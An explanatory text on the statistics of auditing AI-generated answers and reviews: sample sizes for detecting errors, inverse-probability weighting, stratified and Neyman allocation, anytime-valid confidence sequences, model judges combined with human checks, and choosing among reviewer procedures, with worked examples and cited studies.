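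The number of checks needed depends on whether the team wants to detect a problem or measure it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people still understand AI-produced research, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the items fail. At a 4% error rate, the same chance takes 113 checks. For serious harms that occur in about 1% of medical cases, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests checking around 1,000 cases, enough to expect ten such harms, and calls this a minimum for detection. Measurement takes far more work than detection, with about 560 checks needed to estimate the number of errors among the 900 answers to within 9 either way.

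### Weighting by the chance of selection

The team's 150 checks found 42 errors, but 42/150, or 28%, greatly overstates the error rate. The team was certain to check each of the 100 lowest-scored answers and had only a 1-in-18 chance of checking any other. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the difference:

$$\text{estimated errors}=\sum_{\text{checked }i}\frac{y_i}{p_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $p_i$ is the probability that the team would check it. Here the estimate is $40\times1+2\times18=76$ errors, or 7.6% of all answers. The method is unbiased because a wrong answer adds $1/p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1.

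The probabilities can vary with the score, but the team has to know them and none can be zero. If reviewers also pick answers on a hunch, the team can't determine $p_i$ afterwards. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this problem for decisions such as a judge's, which may depend on information missing from the records. The outcomes of the selected cases then generally give only a range of possible values. Getting a single value requires assuming that selection depends only on recorded information and that every kind of case has some chance of being selected.

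The team can give some answers a very small chance of being checked, but this makes the estimate noisy. If an answer has a 1% chance of being checked and the team finds an error in it, that one error adds 100 to the estimate.

Another approach avoids random checks and estimates missed errors by adding up the predicted error probabilities of the unreviewed answers. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that this assumes the probabilities are well calibrated. If they aren't, the total can be badly wrong even when the scores work well for choosing what to review. Gemma's yes-probabilities would be risky to use this way because nearly all of them are close to zero or one. Checking their calibration among high-scored answers would still require a random sample of those answers.

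### What random checks cost

Random checks take time that the team could spend reviewing the next items in the ranking. With ranking A from the earlier examples, the first 100 reviews catch 36 of the 60 errors, and the next 50 in order would catch about 4 or 5 more. A random 50 from the remaining 900 would catch one or two, so using those reviews to estimate missed errors means catching about three fewer.

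Tax authorities face the same choice on a larger scale. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits suspicious returns to collect unpaid tax, and separately audits about 15,000 random returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used nine years of those random audits to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Each year, every method selected 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received audit results for only those. The table shows the results, with errors as percentages of the true average underpayment.

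| Choice of returns | Source of the estimate | Tax recovered | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | Weighted audits | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | Model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Same, with a tenth chosen at random | Model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Same, with a tenth chosen at random | Random tenth only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Random, favouring high predictions | Weighted audits | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% |

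The last method groups returns with similar predictions, picks a group at random with higher odds for groups with higher average predictions, and then picks a random return from that group. It recovered 7% less than choosing only the returns with the highest predictions, and the confidence intervals for the two amounts overlapped. Its estimate was nearly unbiased but much noisier than the one from fully random audits.

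The model's estimate with a random tenth was biased, but it had the smallest typical error when bias and standard deviation were combined. Its error was about 10%, compared with 15% for fully random audits and 25% for the last method. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, because an agency would not normally know how large the bias is. They could measure it only because they had outcomes for every return.

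### Spreading the checks across groups

Stratified auditing divides the answers into groups, or strata, checks a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its size. The score can define the groups without being calibrated, because the accuracy within each group comes from the checks. If group $j$ contains a share $w_j$ of the answers, $S_j$ is the standard deviation of correctness within it and the team checks $n_j$ of its answers, the variance of the overall estimate is roughly

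$$\sum_j \frac{w_j^2 S_j^2}{n_j}.$$

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, of which the model got 80.5% right. The researchers grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they took the same number of answers from every group (uniform allocation) and 2.46 when they took numbers proportional to group size.

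Uniform allocation did badly because most of the answers were in one or two groups, while the small groups got most of the labels. It is easy to confuse with simple random sampling, which ignores the groups. By the usual formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so uniform allocation did worse than ignoring the groups would have. Proportional allocation improved on a simple random sample by only about as much as 50 extra labels would have.

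The most precise split, called Neyman allocation, makes $n_j$ proportional to $w_jS_j$. It requires knowing the accuracy of each group in advance, and in this test it reduced the error only to 2.41 points. It can help more when error rates differ sharply. Suppose that, of the 36 errors among the 900 unreviewed answers, 26 are in the 200 with the lowest scores and 10 are in the other 700. Neyman allocation would put 22 of the 50 checks in the group of 200 and reduce the standard error from about 25 errors to 21.

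That split is less lopsided than the error rates of 13% and 1.4%, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome, $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ for an error rate $e$, differs by a factor of less than three between the groups. To estimate the total number of errors, a team has to check some high-scoring items too, even though it would catch more errors by checking only the lowest-scoring ones.

### Looking at the results as they come in

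An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the team fixed the number of checks in advance. In practice, people look at early results and stop when the answer seems clear. If a team recalculates the interval at ten evenly spaced points, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true rate.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2,\ldots$ that allows for this. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines it by the condition

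$$P(\theta\in C_t\text{ for every }t)\ge 95\%,$$

where $\theta$ is the true value. The team can look after every label and stop whenever it likes.

One way to build such a sequence uses imaginary bets. To test whether 20% of the unreviewed answers are wrong, the team starts with $1 and multiplies it by 1.2 whenever a random check finds a correct answer and by 0.2 whenever it finds an error. If the error rate is 20%, the bet is fair, because $0.8\times1.2+0.2\times0.2=1$. The chance that a fair game ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 5%, so the team can reject 20% once the money reaches $20. With no errors, that takes 17 checks, compared with 14 for a single test planned in advance. To get the interval, the team runs similar bets against every possible error rate, in both directions, and keeps the rates it can't reject.

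The number of checks needed for this flexibility varies a lot between methods. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of wrong labels among 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya, where landowners' payments can depend on the recorded diversity. To estimate that share to within 2 percentage points, an earlier confidence sequence with random checks took a median of 4,021 checks. The researchers' own method, which also uses predicted corrections to reduce noise, took 814 with random checks and 603 when the sampling favoured large groups with uncertain labels, much as in Neyman allocation.

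On three other datasets, the same change in sampling reduced the number of checks needed by 4% to 19%. The reduction is small when the groups are about equally uncertain. Another earlier method chooses records in proportion to their predicted chance of being wrong, so it checks too few of the records that look safe. On the Kenyan data, it usually missed the target even after 5,000 checks, but it also calculates its intervals differently, which may be part of the reason.

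### Using model judges to guide the checks

A model judge can give an opinion on every answer, including those that no person checks. Suppose the judge's predicted probability of error is $q$ and the team checks the answer with probability $p$. An unchecked answer adds $q$ to the estimated number of errors, and a checked one adds

$$q+\frac{y-q}{p}.$$

Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer a probability $q=0.1$ of being wrong, and the answer has a probability $p=0.25$ of being checked. It adds 0.1 to the estimated number of errors if nobody checks it and 3.7 if someone does. The average is $0.75\times0.1+0.25\times3.7=1$, the correct count for one wrong answer, even though the judge was badly wrong. A better judge makes the estimate less noisy, but the estimate is unbiased with any judge.

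*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a version of this correction with a confidence sequence. As labels arrive, the method estimates where human verdicts are hardest to predict and selects those items for checking more often, while giving every item a minimum chance of selection. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. The guarantee assumes that new items keep coming from the same population, so it would not cover a model update halfway through.

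Judges are less useful when people label only enough answers to measure the judge's error rates and then rely on its verdicts. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of all answers, a share $s$ of correct ones and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the share of answers that are correct is $(a-f)/(s-f)$. For a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, the denominator is 0.35, so an error of one percentage point in $a$ changes the estimated accuracy by nearly three percentage points.

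Choi and colleagues tested whether a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed, using 56 pairs of a judge and a model on MMLU-Pro. The judge did so in only 6 pairs, even assuming unlimited free verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but measuring Sonnet's error rates would take four times as many labels as checking a random sample directly. On a benchmark that includes images, no pair saved labels.

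### Choosing a reviewer from partial evidence

A team may only need to know which of several review procedures is best. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that finding the best one can take far fewer checks than measuring how good each one is. The procedures in the paper either keep a model's draft answer or replace it with one from a reviewer, another model that has read the draft.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. They then reviewed a third model's draft answers, 786 of which were right. Haiku corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 762 right. GPT-5.4 mini corrected 93 and changed 66 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 813 right. This difference could not have been predicted from the two models' own scores on the questions, which were equal.

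To compare two procedures, a team needs to check only the questions where their final answers differ. If one procedure is 12 correct answers ahead and 10 unchecked disagreements remain, the other can't catch up, so the team can stop. The conclusion is certain for that batch and needs no random sampling, provided the checks are right.

Bui and Mai tested this on 700 questions. Each of four models wrote the drafts in turn while the other three reviewed them, and the audit accepted any procedure within 7 correct answers of the best. Checking in random order took an average of 599 checks. Skipping the questions where all procedures agreed reduced this to 250, and a rule that picks the disagreements most likely to settle the choice reduced it to 223. The best simple order took 239, so most of the saving came from ignoring agreements. On numerical reports checked by a small model, the rule took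 157 of a possible 256 checks, and a rival method took 154.

On new multiple-choice questions, the chosen procedures were 2.9 points more accurate than those chosen using the reviewers' scores alone (95% interval 1.5 to 4.4). Procedures chosen with all 700 answers checked did about as well, so the gain came from judging reviewers by the answers they would release. On the numerical reports, the estimated gain was zero.

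Reviews may cost money too. Suppose a review costs $1, a verified answer costs $4, and the reviewer agrees with the draft three times out of four. Buying the review first then costs $2 per question on average, because no verified answer is needed when the reviewer agrees. Over a batch of eight questions, a flexible order saved little. When a review cost a quarter as much as a verified answer, as in this example, a flexible order was no cheaper than always buying the review first. When reviews cost $4 and verified answers $1, the average cost was $22.31 with a flexible order and $22.50 when the verified answer always came first.

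Reviewers who check only disagreements learn almost nothing about the errors that every procedure shares. Bui and Mai also compared two procedures for producing 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two procedures gave different figures in only five reports, and both were wrong in all five, which proved that they were equally accurate. Recalculating the other 43 showed that 35 were also wrong, so each procedure was right in only 8 of the 48 reports. Checking three of the 43 at random would have had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of these shared errors.
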